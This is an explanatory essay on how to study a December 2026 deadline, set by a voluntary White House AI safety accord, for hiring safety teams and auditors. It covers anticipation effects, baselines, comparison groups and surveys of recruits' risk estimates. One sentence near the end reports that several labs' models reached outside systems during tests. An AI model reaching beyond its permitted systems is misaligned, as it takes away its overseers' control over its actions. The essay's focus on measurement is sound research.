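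### The deadline of 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary AI safety accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to have an internal team to check that safety controls work and that the company fixes any problems. It also calls for each to have an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members to oversee the work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year.

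The new teams may bring in people who have never worked on AI safety, such as security engineers and auditors from other industries. A staffing deadline is also not evidence about how dangerous AI is, so it looks like a shock to membership, and researchers know its date beforehand.

The 31 December date is only a rough marker of when people arrived. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could also meet the deadline for an internal team by renaming an existing group. Researchers would do better to record when each person accepted a job and what they did before than to treat everyone as arriving on 31 December.

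Announcing a change in advance also encourages people to act before it happens. Few companies could advertise, interview and hire a whole team from outside the field in the four weeks after 3 December, so any that meet the deadline this way probably started earlier. If 60 outsiders eventually join these teams, 45 before the deadline and 15 in January, a comparison of late December with late January would count only the 15.

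Beliefs can also change early. People who think outside audits make AI safer may have lowered their estimate of the risk in September, while people who fear voluntary pledges will delay proper laws may have raised theirs. If both groups had finished revising by December, surveys just before and just after the deadline would show no change, even if the accord had changed many minds.

Economists have faced the same problem in studying American doctors. Malani and Reif (2010), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, found that the estimated effect of tort reform on the supply of doctors doubled when they allowed for anticipation. The size of any such effect is doubtful, since *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians* (2016) examined nine states that later capped malpractice damages and found no evidence that the total number of doctors treating patients had risen. But if doctors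 do move before a law takes effect, a study that starts on the day it takes effect will count them as having been there all along.

For this reason, Muñoz and colleagues advise against before-and-after comparisons of expected events. Bertoli and colleagues reply that whether such a comparison is sound depends on the alternative the researcher has in mind. Early December is a good baseline for asking what would have happened if the companies had postponed the deadline at the last minute, because the weeks before the deadline would have been the same. It seems more useful to ask how the whole accord changed the field, and that requires a baseline from before 29 September.

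A comparison from an earlier baseline also covers other events, including most of AI's mathematical results that autumn. The accord also followed reports from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and it includes a request that companies prevent such incidents. Such news could have raised people's estimates of the risk even without the accord.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so their safety staff could serve as a comparison group that hears the same news without facing the deadline. But both groups of companies compete for the same people. If the signatories hired 20 safety researchers away from Microsoft and Amazon, the gap in staff numbers between the two groups would widen by 40, even though the field had gained no members.

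The best opportunity may be to study the new recruits. Suppose 60 outsiders who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% join a field of 1,100 people who average 25%. The field's average falls by about 0.8 points without anyone changing their mind. The panel would be too small to detect this drop from its answers alone, but researchers could calculate it by counting the recruits and surveying their beliefs.

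To learn how joining affects people's beliefs, researchers should survey recruits after they accept an offer but before they start work, and again six months later. If the recruits' average answer rose from 10% to 20%, they might have learned something from their new colleagues, or they might just have watched AI improve for another half-year. Applicants who narrowly missed out on the same jobs would have seen the same improvements, so comparing their answers with the recruits' would help separate the two explanations.
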